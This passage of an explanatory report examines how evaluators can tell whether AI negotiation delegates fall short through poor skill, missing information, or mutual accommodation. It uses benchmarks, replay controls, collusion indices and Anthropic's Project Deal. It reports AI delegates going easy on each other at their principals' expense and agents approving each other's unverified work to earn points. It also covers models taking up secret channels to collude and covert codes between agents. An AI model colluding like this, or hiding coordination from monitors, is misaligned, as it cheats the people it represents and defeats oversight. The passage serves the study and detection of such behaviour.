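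The ranking changed little when Zhang and colleagues replaced the invented prices with the price histories of real Amazon products. But a model's skill depended on its role. Twelve of the 13 models won a larger share per deal as sellers than as buyers, and for Claude Opus 4.7 the difference was almost 14 percentage points.

### Calculating the best possible play

Zhang and colleagues compared each model with the oracle, the best possible strategy against the program. The oracle is given the formulas and how common each type is, but not the program's type. It updates the probability of each type after every reply.

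The calculation starts from the last round and works backwards. At each point the oracle compares three moves. Accepting brings a known gain, and leaving brings nothing. The value of making an offer is the chance that the program accepts it times the gain from that offer, plus the chance that the program makes a counter-offer times the value of the resulting position in the next round.

Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76% of what the oracle earned, and GPT-4o-mini earned 22%. These figures slightly understate the models' skill because the oracle sees directly whether the program's wording is meant to be friendly or pressing, while a delegate has to judge this from the message.

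### Revealing the hidden information in steps

To explain the remaining gap, Zhang and colleagues compared four results on the same kinds of scenario:

1. The delegate plays normally and has to infer the program's type.
2. In every round, the delegate also receives the correct probabilities, including the likely range of the program's limit.
3. The delegate learns the program's actual type.
4. The oracle plays.

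The improvement from the first result to the second measures how much the delegate loses to faulty inference. The improvement from the second to the third measures how much it loses to the remaining uncertainty. The difference between the third and the fourth measures how much it loses by failing to act well on full information, which Zhang and colleagues call control. These three losses add up to the whole gap between the delegate and the oracle.

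| Model | Result as a share of the oracle's | Faulty inference | Remaining uncertainty | Failure to act on full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 22% | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 1% | 130% | −31% |

The last three columns are shares of each model's own gap, and the gaps differ greatly in size. Failure to act on full information reduced GPT-4o-mini's earnings by about 76% of what the oracle earned, but reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by only about 7%.

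GPT-4o-mini's problem was clearly a lack of skill, because knowing the buyer's limit doesn't help a delegate that won't name a price below it. In one negotiation, it could sell for as little as 30.9 and the buyer would pay up to 51.6. It asked for 90, refused to lower its price, and left after a single counter-offer.

The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 are harder to interpret. This example shows how a part can exceed 100% or fall below zero. A buyer would pay up to 120 for fast delivery and has one offer left. Given the seller's behavior so far, there is a 60% chance that its minimum price is 85 and a 40% chance that it is 105. An offer of 85 gains the buyer 35 in 60% of cases, or 21 on average. An offer of 105 always succeeds but gains only 15, so the oracle offers 85.

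The buyer's delegate is cautious and offers 105. It still offers 105 when it has the correct probabilities. When it learns the seller's actual minimum, it offers 2 more than that.

| Situation | Buyer's average surplus | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate plays normally | 15 | |
| Delegate has the correct probabilities | 15 | Inference: 0 (0%) |
| Delegate knows the seller's minimum | 25 | Uncertainty: 10 (167%) |
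| Oracle | 21 | Control: −4 (−67%) |

The gap is 6, the difference between 21 and 15. Learning the minimum was worth 10 to the delegate, more than the gap. The delegate then did better than the oracle, which had to guess, so the last part of the gap is negative. Claude Opus 4.7 shows the same pattern.

The labels can also mislead, as the example shows. The delegate lost 6 because it didn't use the probabilities, but the test attributes this loss to uncertainty. The oracle faced the same uncertainty and avoided the loss. Only the other 4 of the 10 depended on learning the seller's minimum. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.7 could have avoided about 99 of its 130 percentage points of loss by making better use of the correct probabilities, and only the other 31 depended on learning the program's type. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that the stronger models struggled with decisions under uncertainty.

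A delegate can fail to make full use of its information even when its figure for control is negative. A buyer that knew the seller's minimum could have won 27 on average, 2 more than the delegate did. Evaluators could measure this loss by calculating the result of a second oracle that knows the type. That comparison would still be somewhat unfair to the delegate, which knows the type but not the formulas behind the program's responses.

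A negative figure for inference, such as GPT-4o-mini's −6%, means the delegate did worse with the correct probabilities than without them. The extra numbers may have distracted it.

Other results confirm that information alone helped these models little. Every model won less from families whose wording revealed their stance than from families whose wording revealed nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each won about 6 percentage points less. Friendly wording seems to have drawn larger concessions from them, and pressure made them negotiate worse. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about the program's type but ranked only ninth in surplus.

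### What a script leaves out

When a buyer's delegate makes a generous offer, a seller's delegate might respond in kind, and both might then stop bargaining hard. The seller in TERMS-Bench is a program that can't reciprocate in this way. It concedes less after the delegate makes a concession, and its price formulas ignore what the delegate writes. TERMS-Bench therefore gives a baseline for how well a delegate bargains when leniency earns no goodwill. It can reveal a delegate that is lenient toward everyone, but it can't detect two delegates going easy on each other.

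An evaluator can still use the same steps with a live counterpart. Suppose two delegates agree on slow delivery at 85, which gains the buyer 15. When the evaluator shows the seller's briefing to the buyer's delegate, the delegates agree on fast delivery at 105, and the buyer gains 25. If the seller's delegate would have accepted 95 for fast delivery, the buyer could have gained 35. Missing information then accounts for 10 of the 20 the buyer lost.

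The other 10 falls into the last part, failure to act well on full information. The test can't distinguish a delegate that lost it by miscalculating from one that was able to press for 95 but unwilling to. The evaluator would also have to estimate the 95 from the best result any delegate achieved against the same counterpart.

### Asking for a better package offline

To find out whether a delegate could have done better, an evaluator can test its abilities outside the negotiation. TERMS-Bench involves only price, so it can't test whether a delegate recognises a good trade between two terms. To test that, the evaluator can show the delegate the finished contract, with no counterpart present, and ask for a package that would be better for its principal and that the other side should still accept.

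The answer means different things depending on what the delegate knows:

| What the delegate receives | What it shows if the delegate suggests fast delivery |
|---|---|
| Both principals' values for every term | It can find a better package when nothing is hidden |
| Its own briefing and the transcript | It knew enough during the negotiation to try fast delivery |
| Its own briefing and one question to the other side | It knows what it needs to find out, if it asks what speed costs |

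A delegate that fails even when shown both principals' values probably lacks the skill. If it succeeds with both sets of values but fails with only its own briefing, it lacked either information about the other principal's values or the ability to infer them. If it succeeds with only its own briefing, something else kept it from suggesting fast delivery during the negotiation.

A delegate that finds a better package when asked may have missed it in the negotiation for reasons other than leniency. Asking the question gives it a hint that a better package exists, which it wouldn't get while negotiating. The evaluator should therefore include some contracts that can't be improved, to identify delegates that suggest faster delivery for every contract without recognising when it would help. The number of attempts also matters, because a delegate that finds the package once in ten tries would usually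 miss it in a real negotiation.

Before training their small model, Hua and colleagues tested two of its narrower abilities. The model identified what its counterpart wanted 62% of the time and predicted the counterpart's next move about 54% of the time. Training on worked examples raised its accuracy at predicting moves by roughly 30 percentage points. The trained versions that predicted moves better also got better deals, while identifying preferences made little difference. A delegate may therefore know what the other side wants and still misjudge how it will react to an offer.

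### Stronger instructions and offers without words

If a delegate does better when told to push harder, it already had some ability that it wasn't using. Microsoft's defensive prompt raised GPT-5.4's scores in this way. The instruction should be general, such as "get the best deal you can", because naming the missing tactic, as in "ask about delivery speed", also gives the delegate information.

If a prompt doesn't improve a delegate's scores, that is much weaker evidence about its skill than an improvement would be. Microsoft's prompt barely changed GPT-4.1's scores, but the same model won 80% of the surplus in Hua and colleagues' version of the price task.

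A delegate may need training before it can follow a useful method well, so instructions alone can make the method look useless. Hua and colleagues told their small model to infer the counterpart's preferences, choose a move and predict the response. Its average score over four negotiation games fell from 0.454 to 0.353, and its score in a job negotiation fell by more than half. When they then trained the model on examples in which GPT-5.2 followed the same three steps, its average rose to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on GPT-5.2's moves without the reasoning.

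To test whether conversation was part of the problem, Zhang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with three models and a counterpart that sent prices but no messages. The models did as well as before or better against every family except Strategic, and their ranking stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini's share of the surplus rose from 19% to 22%.

The counterpart's messages therefore gave these models little they could use. Messages are more valuable in a negotiation over several terms. If two live delegates still do better when they exchange only numbers, the conversation may have made them bargain less firmly or confused them.

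### How far training raises results

Training can show what a model is capable of after other tests have failed. SocialRL is Hua and colleagues' method for training a model to negotiate, mainly by rewarding it for the final result. They applied it to Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and is far smaller than the leading models. They trained a separate copy for each of six tasks:

| Task | Before training | After training | GPT-5.5, no extra training |
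|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Second-hand goods from Craigslist | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Job offer with five terms | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Buying a product | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

All scores run from 0 to 1, but the formulas differ between tasks, so gains in different tasks aren't comparable. The 4-billion-parameter model's average rose from 0.39 to 0.62, about the same as GPT-4.1's but below GPT-5.5's 0.71. Since a model that small can learn to score 0.84 in the buying task, a larger model's lower score there would be hard to blame on its size.

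### Missing skill or a changed disposition?

A higher score after training doesn't show whether the model learned something new or became willing to do what it could already do. Before training, the model often opened sensibly in the game with books, hats and balls, but gave in when the other side refused. In one case hats and balls were worth 5 each to it and books were worth nothing, yet it accepted a single book. In the camping game it asked for all three packages of food and dropped to one after a single refusal. These opening offers suggest that the model could already tell which items to ask for and that training mostly taught it not to give in, which looks more like a change of disposition than a new skill.

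After training, delegates in the camping game became firmer without sounding colder. The share of polite messages rose from 16% to 59%, and the share of firm ones rose from 1% to 11%. Politeness is therefore a poor sign that a delegate is soft.

Haggling over Craigslist goods looks more like a missing skill. Rewards alone didn't improve the model there, because it rarely tried a low opening offer and so had little success to learn from. Hua and colleagues first had to show it examples. Their averages imply the following offers on an item with a list price of $275 and a target price of $209:

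| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| Trained | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

Even here the distinction is blurred. The untrained model opened below its target 3% of the time, so it was able to. But a good result also takes patience in later rounds. If a model makes each of three necessary moves only 3% of the time, independently, it will make all three in about one negotiation in 37,000. Rewards can hardly reinforce a strategy that rare, even though the model is capable of every step.

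The way the gains carried over to other tasks is better evidence. Training on Craigslist goods raised the score for buying a product from 0.17 to 0.49, and training on buying a product raised the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50. But the copy trained to buy a product got worse at negotiating a job offer, with its score falling from 0.48 to 0.37. If training had only corrected a general tendency to concede too easily, each copy should have improved at every task. Training seems to have taught habits that suit haggling over a price, some of which do harm when the two sides need to trade one term for another.

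Keeping a secret requires less bargaining skill, so training for discretion makes a useful comparison. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained three small models to protect their principals' private information and resist manipulation. After each reply, they used a second language model to try to infer the principal's secrets from the conversation. The reward was a task-progress score minus half of a leakage score. A reply that revealed a serious secret with a weight of 3 but kept a minor one with a weight of 1 would have a leakage score of 3/4. Refusing to engage earned no reward because it made no progress.

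Training cut leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter models, but progress scores rose by at most 11 points. The trained 4-billion-parameter model also did better on Li and Shi's PrincipalBench than an earlier model twice its size that other researchers had trained for loyalty, so it had learned more than how to do well on one test.

Much of the drop in leakage probably comes from a change in disposition, since any of these models can leave a budget out of a message. Some of it comes from skill, because a delegate also has to notice which harmless-looking remarks reveal the budget. The gain is weak evidence of the terms principals would get, because Huang and colleagues had a judge rate progress one reply at a time and didn't measure the surplus from a finished deal.

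## Deciding whether a shortfall shows mutual accommodation

Each test so far rules out some explanations for a shortfall and leaves others open. An evaluator who runs several of them on the same pair of delegates can compare the pattern of results with what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Evaluator reveals the missing information | A different model of similar skill replaces the partner | The partner makes the same offers but can't reciprocate | Evaluator asks the delegate offline for a better deal |
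|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Result improves | Little change | Little change | Finds one only when shown both principals' values |
| Poor skill | Little change | Little change | Little change | Usually fails, even with both principals' values |
| Softness toward everyone | Little change | Little change | Little change | Finds one |
| Shared habits | Little change | Result improves | Little change | Often finds one |
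| Mutual accommodation | Little change | Result improves | Result improves | Finds one |

Shared habits and mutual accommodation produce similar results in most of these tests. Two copies of a model that discuss only price will each do better with a partner that brings up delivery, and so will two delegates that stopped searching because of each other. Only the test in which the partner can't reciprocate distinguishes the two.

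Behaviour that looks like accommodation can also come from poor negotiating skill. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated a car sale with ten terms, and some received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. When only the seller had this list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. The sellers' reasoning showed that they understood what the buyer wanted, but they moved toward it without reliably asking for anything in return.

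When Cosentino and colleagues made the delegates write down what they would give and ask for before each offer, the final deals were no more efficient. This suggests that the delegates couldn't turn what they knew into a good trade, though an observer could easily conclude instead that the seller's delegate was going easy on the buyer's. The result doesn't rule out leniency, because the researchers never varied whether the partner could return a concession.

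### What has to stay the same

To test for mutual accommodation, an evaluator has to change the partner's ability to respond or reciprocate while keeping its offers and skill the same. If the new partner also makes better offers, the delegate may do better for that reason alone.

Few experiments meet this condition. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) had language models set prices in competition with each other. Two patient models raised prices by 22%, but a patient model and a short-sighted one raised them by only 10%. A short-sighted partner has less reason to return a favour, but it also sets different prices, so either difference could explain the smaller increase. The scripted counterpart in TERMS-Bench can't reciprocate, but its offers differ from those a live delegate would make.

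Li and colleagues used the same reasoning when they questioned delegates after a negotiation had ended. The transcript was the only information a delegate had about its partner. The researchers kept the transcript fixed and changed one other thing, so they could be sure that a different answer didn't come from new information.

Returning favours can be good bargaining, so showing that a delegate responds to reciprocity is not enough to establish mutual accommodation. If the buyer's delegate pays 15 more and the seller's delegate responds by offering fast delivery, both principals gain. The evaluator also has to show that the principal would have done better if its delegate had been firmer with the same live partner.

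### Replaying a recorded partner

A replay control keeps the seller's offers the same. The evaluator records a negotiation, then has the buyer's delegate negotiate again with a program that repeats the seller's recorded messages in order.

The test works only if the delegate knows that the offers come from a recording. Otherwise it receives the same messages as before and will respond the same way, apart from chance. So the evaluator should run the replay in two versions, telling the delegate in one that its counterpart will react to its offers and in the other that the counterpart's offers are fixed. If the delegate concedes less when it believes the offers are fixed, its concessions depended on what it expected in return. A perfectly loyal delegate might also concede less, since a concession can't win anything from a recording, so the evaluator also needs the comparison with a firmer delegate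 and a live partner.

The replay becomes unreliable once the delegate departs from the recorded negotiation. Suppose the seller's delegate originally offered slow delivery at 95, 90 and then 85, and the buyer's delegate accepted 85. In the replay, the buyer's delegate responds to the first offer by proposing fast delivery at 105. The program replies with its next recorded offer, slow delivery at 90, which looks like a refusal. A live seller might well have agreed, because it gains 25 from fast delivery at 105 and only 20 from slow delivery at 90. The replay therefore gives the buyer's delegate no credit for the one move that could have recovered the joint loss.

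Recordings of accommodating pairs are also likely to be short. If the delegate rejects 85, there is no fourth offer to replay. To get a longer recording, an evaluator can have the seller negotiate with a stubborn buyer, then use that recording in both versions of the test.

No published study appears to have used a replay control to test for mutual accommodation between negotiators. The closest is *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026), which used replays to test changes to a bargaining program. The program had competed against people and other AI systems over how to divide a pot of money that lost value each round. For each of three periods, Srivastava and Aqlan replayed 4,000 of its games with different versions of the program. The opponents repeated their recorded offers, and a statistical model estimated which new offers they would have accepted.

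When the final version of the program played, the recordings determined between 81% and 100% of the opponents' decisions. For the versions that differed most from it, they determined only 34% to 77%, and the model had to supply the rest. One change to the program lowered its score by 188 points in live games, or about 2.4 percentile points. Two replays correctly showed a loss but estimated it at 379 and 356 points, roughly double the live result.

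Replays can also mislead when they rely on assumptions about how opponents would have behaved. Removing a set of safeguards from the program appeared to lower its score by between 939 and 1,130 points, but the loss disappeared in the replays where the recording determined every opponent move. The estimated loss came almost entirely from the assumptions. Evaluators should therefore separately report results that don't depend on them.

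Replaying one decision at a time avoids the problem. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) does this in a simulated market. It compares how an intended partner and an outsider in the same position react to a recorded message. The method is meant to detect private codes, and two delegates can be lenient with each other without one. An evaluator could adapt it by asking a delegate for only its next offer. This would show whether the delegate asks for less when it expects a favour in return, but not how much its principal loses.

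A delegate may also go easy on its partner because the partner sounds friendly. A replay that keeps the original messages can't detect this, so the evaluator needs a second replay with the same offers in neutral wording. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used a similar method in a game where players try to identify hidden opponents. The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day and resumed them with one player's language rewritten. They also resumed every game unchanged to measure how much the model's responses varied by chance.

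### Checking the test on known cases

An evaluator can find out how often a test is wrong by running it on pairs whose behaviour is known. To create a case of mutual accommodation, the evaluator can tell two capable delegates to settle early with each other, even when they could win more, and to bargain hard with everyone else. A good test should flag this pair, but not two weak models with ordinary instructions or two delegates told to be lenient toward everybody.

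The weak pairs should lose about as much as the accommodating pairs. If the accommodating pairs lose 20 on average and the weak pairs lose 5, a test that only measured the size of the loss would seem to tell them apart.

The evaluator also has to check that the instructions worked. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models a private channel that would help them and a partner beat the other players. GPT-4.1 always accepted, but only 30% of its offers led to an alliance because it often chose a partner that refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused when the offer described the channel as unfair and always accepted when the wording was neutral. A delegate told bluntly to betray its principal might also refuse, and the evaluator would then count an honest pair as an accommodating one.

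Scripted delegates avoid this difficulty because their rules are known exactly. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) ran five hand-written strategies through the same negotiation as its language models. One never conceded, another reciprocated concessions, and neither did well. GPT-5.2 behaved like the script that never conceded. A DeepSeek model behaved like the reciprocating script, often softening its position but never closing a deal. The successful scripts conceded unprompted as time ran out. Reciprocity can therefore lead to deadlock as well as settling too early.

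Accommodation that develops without instructions may be harder to detect than a planted case, so planted cases probably overstate how sensitive a test is. Rewards can produce a more natural case. Cahyono's agents learned to approve each other's unverified work because doing so earned points, and he compared them with pairs that never received points. He also took the agents' histories from before the approvals began, when they had mostly rejected each other's work, and changed the rule to allow approval. The next verdict was an approval in 88 of 90 cases, so the agents weren't simply copying their earlier behaviour.

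### Sample size and false alarms

Even a well-designed comparison needs many negotiations. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a pairing effect of 5 percentage points between two models, using the average results of all four combinations of buyer and seller. If the results of individual negotiations have a standard deviation of 20 points and each combination negotiates n times, the standard error of the estimate is √(4 × 20²/n), or 40/√n. The evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level if the effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. Setting 5 equal to 2.8 × 40/√n gives an n of about 500, or 2,000 negotiations in total. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 125 negotiations per combination.

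Using the same cases for all four combinations reduces the number of negotiations needed, because differences between cases cancel out. If those differences account for half of the variance, about 250 negotiations per combination are enough. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues go further by reusing the same random draws for every model.

Testing many models makes a false positive more likely. If an evaluator tests ten models that don't accommodate their copies, each at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% for each model keeps the overall risk near 5%, but raises the number of negotiations needed to about 850 per combination.

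Most alarms will be false if accommodation is rare. Suppose 2% of pairs accommodate each other, and a test detects 80% of these but also flags 5% of the other pairs. Out of 1,000 pairs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 accommodating pairs | 16 | 4 |
| 980 other pairs | 49 | 931 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about a quarter, are correct. Nobody knows how common accommodation is. If its rate were 20% instead of the 2% assumed here, 80% of the same test's alarms would be correct.

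The false alarm rate matters just as much, and a small validation study can't measure it precisely. If a test flags 5 out of 100 weak pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. With accommodation at 2%, the share of alarms that are correct would then range from 43% down to 13%.

A second test can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same accuracy, it would confirm about 13 of the 16 correct alarms and only 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones, so 84% of the confirmed alarms would be right. But if half of the falsely flagged pairs also failed the second test, because the same weakness set off both, only about a third of the confirmed alarms would be right. A replay and an offline question work better together than two versions of partner replacement, because they are prone to different errors.

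### A collusion index from algorithmic pricing

Economists have faced a similar problem with programs that set prices. When two sellers' programs both charge high prices, they may be colluding or they may simply be bad at competing. Collusion benefits the sellers at their customers' expense, whereas mutual accommodation harms the delegates' own principals, but some of the economists' tests for telling collusion from poor competition can still be useful.

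Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated pairs of sellers whose programs learned prices by trial and error. They measured the result with an index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The score is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly would. The programs scored between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how quickly they learned and how much they experimented.

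An evaluator could build a similar index for negotiation, where 0 is the joint surplus created by two loyal delegates and 1 is the joint surplus created by a pair the evaluator has set up to accommodate each other. In the delivery example, loyal delegates would create a surplus of 35, and two delegates that settle for slow delivery would create 15. A pair that averages 27 would score (35 − 27)/(35 − 15), or 0.4. A pair that is merely bad at negotiating could get the same score, so the index measures the loss but doesn't identify its cause.

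Calvano and colleagues likewise don't treat high prices as proof of collusion. They therefore tested programs that had no memory, and so couldn't punish a rival for cutting its price, and programs that gave little weight to future profits. In both cases, most of the extra profit disappeared. These tests are much like pairing a delegate with a partner that can't reciprocate. An evaluator could do something similar by telling delegates that they will never meet again.

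Calvano and colleagues also forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern, but their further tests point to a different explanation. When they forced a program to raise its price instead, which helps the rival, the rival still cut its price in 960 pairs. Pairs with randomly generated pricing rules returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for the trained pairs. A return to high prices is therefore weak evidence of a punishment strategy.

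When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs that had trained separately, a price-based version of the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so high prices did depend on the pairing. Together with the other results, this drop looks more like an effect of the shared habits in the table of predictions, though an evaluator who had only replaced the partner might have taken it as proof of collusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes another way a pair of programs can reach high prices without punishment. If both are slow to learn that competing is profitable, both rate high prices more favorably.

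Testing the reaction to both a cut and a rise also works well for negotiation. From the same saved point, the evaluator can have the seller's delegate make an unusually generous offer in one run and an unusually tough one in another. A buyer's delegate that returns favours should concede more after the generous offer. If it concedes equally after both, it probably concedes easily to everyone.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote two pricing rules that actually punished price cuts, in the same format as the learned rules. This showed that the format could express punishment, so the learned rules didn't lack it because of a technical limit.

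### Auditing one side for regret

A regret-based audit checks whether a seller could have earned more by pricing differently, given what its competitors did. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, use calibrated regret, which is the average gain from the best rule for replacing each price that the seller used with another:

regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

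Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round, and σ is the replacement rule.

Calibrated regret allows a different replacement for each price, which prevents a seller from hiding collusion. In one of their examples, a seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its competitor. A simpler audit would clear the seller because no single price would earn it more. But the seller could earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret reveals this.

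Hartline and colleagues count almost no regret as evidence that a seller isn't colluding, because such a seller is already responding to the market about as well as it can. Failing their audit for low regret doesn't prove collusion, since an incompetent seller would fail too. They are willing to forbid both colluding and incompetent sellers because good pricing programs can pass. A principal choosing a delegate could likewise reject any that gives up too much surplus, though the audit wouldn't show whether the delegate was weak or lenient.

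The audit examines one seller at a time, and the same approach is useful for negotiation. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, argues that collusion requires both sides to be complicit. If one seller charges too much and the other plays its best response, prices may be high, but the two aren't colluding. Likewise, if the buyer's delegate is playing its best response and the seller's delegate concedes too much, only the seller's delegate is at fault. An evaluator should therefore test each delegate separately before concluding that they accommodate each other.

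The regret formula is harder to apply to negotiation because it assumes that competitors would have set the same prices in that round whatever the seller did, whereas an offer in a negotiation is meant to change what the other side does next. The evaluator therefore needs to compare whole strategies against a counterpart that reacts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a one-period price cut lost money in 92% of their pairs, but the best complete strategy against the same partner earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own. A delegate may likewise seem to have had no better option if the evaluator changes only one of its offers.

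An audit also has to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller never charged. The original version required sellers to charge every possible price at least occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped this requirement and assumed the highest regret consistent with the data. An evaluator who did this for the buyer in the delivery example would assume that the seller might have accepted fast delivery at 85, because nobody asked about it. The buyer's delegate would then have a shortfall of 30. Almost any delegate that discussed only price would fail such an audit, which may be too harsh if the delegate had no reason to think that speed mattered.

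The results also depend on what the auditor believes about the seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues showed that a program that set high prices could pass if the auditor allowed for costs far above the true ones, since high prices are reasonable for a seller with high costs. In the same way, a delegate can pass if the evaluator has only a vague estimate of its principal's interests. Fast delivery costs the seller 10 more than slow delivery. If the evaluator knows that speed is worth between 25 and 35 to the buyer, agreeing on slow delivery was clearly a mistake. If the evaluator knows only that it is worth between 5 and 35, slow delivery might have been the right choice.

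## Measuring harm in live markets

An evaluator who studies real deals usually lacks even a rough estimate of what speed is worth to the buyer. Suppose a firm wants to audit its purchasing delegate, and the file for one order contains the instructions, the messages and a contract for slow delivery at 85. Nobody recorded the firm's reservation value, so the evaluator can't tell whether the deal beat the alternative. Nobody recorded the seller's limit either, so the evaluator knows that the seller's delegate accepted 85 but not whether it would have accepted 76. The file also leaves out deals that nobody proposed, such as fast delivery, and sellers that the delegate never contacted.

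### Project Deal

Anthropic's Project Deal shows how much an experiment can recover without most of that information. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office who had belongings to sell, and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their delegate should behave. For a week, the delegates posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting their principals.

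Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings. In two of them, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants completed a survey before learning which market was real and that the models differed. The real market, which used only Opus, produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then met to exchange the goods.

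| Result | Opus compared with Haiku | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | The two mixed markets |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher, not statistically significant | The two mixed markets |
| Price of an item that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | 44 items |
| Price as the seller, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | All 782 deals in the four markets |
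| Price as the buyer, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | All 782 deals in the four markets |

The last two figures come from comparing prices for the same item across markets, which was possible for the 161 items that sold at least twice. The average price was $20.05, so a better delegate was worth about 12% or 13% of that to a buyer or a seller.

When an Opus delegate sold to a Haiku delegate, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus delegates. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that buyers saved by having an Opus delegate. The two averages cover different items, which probably explains part of the discrepancy, but Opus sellers may also have done especially well against Haiku buyers.

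Participants barely noticed any of this. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. These averages could hide some unfairness if the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, because deals unfair to Haiku buyers would cancel out deals unfair to Haiku sellers. But the other survey questions also suggest that participants barely noticed a difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance.

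### What random assignment identifies

Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, people with Opus had no systematic advantage in their belongings or instructions. The difference in deals per person therefore measures the effect of giving someone Opus instead of Haiku in a market where about half of the other delegates use each model.

The price differences are less reliable. Delegates chose whom to trade with, so neither the pairings nor the set of completed deals was random. Anthropic acknowledges that if Opus was better at finding promising deals, the figures may overstate its advantage in haggling. An evaluator trying to explain a shortfall would want to know which skill was responsible, even though the seller gets the same money either way.

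Participants also chose their agents' instructions. Items from people who had asked for aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but those people had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After controlling for asking price, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on sale price.

The results also don't show what would happen if everybody got the better model. If the two price effects add up, moving the seller from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68 and moving the buyer lowers it by $2.45, for a net increase of 23 cents. Nearly all of the price advantage is money that one participant takes from another.

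The same may be true of the extra deals. In a mixed market, about 35 people had Haiku. If Opus would have brought each of them 2.07 more deals without taking any from others, an all-Opus market should have closed about 36 more deals than a mixed one, since every deal has two parties. The real market, which was all Opus, closed 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199. For the two all-Opus markets to average 36 more deals than the two mixed ones, the second all-Opus market would have had to close about 241, or 55 more than the real one closed with the same model. Opus more likely won many of its extra deals at the expense of people with Haiku.

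### Why a gap between models isn't a shortfall

The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Having Haiku instead of Opus cost the seller $27, but this difference doesn't show the most the seller could have gotten.

In the published Opus-to-Opus negotiation for the bike, the seller's delegate suggested $75, the buyer's delegate offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. The buyer's delegate had said in its first post that it could spend up to $100 on the right bike. If the buyer would have paid up to $80 for this one, Opus got its seller $15 less than it could have, and Haiku got the seller $42 less. If the buyer's limit was $65, Opus got the highest possible price.

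The deal also resembles the one for slow delivery at 85, since in both, two copies of one model settled exactly halfway. They may have been going easy on each other, or the seller's delegate may have judged correctly that a bike in need of repair wouldn't sell for more. Without knowing the buyer's limit, we can't tell which from the messages.

A gap of zero between two models also wouldn't show that either serves its principal well. If each model won its principal 5 out of an attainable surplus of 35, random assignment would show no difference between them, even though each principal would be missing 30.

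### Four methods for principals, firms and regulators

| Method | Data needed | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of delegates | Who got which delegate, and every result, including failures to agree | Participants affect each other's results |
| Comparison with market prices | Prices and full terms of similar deals | The deals differ in ways that the data omit |
| Simulated re-runs of logged cases | Complete messages, both briefings and the model versions | The simulated counterpart may respond differently from the real one |
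| Test principals | Assigned values, working accounts and money for real purchases | Test cases may not resemble ordinary ones |

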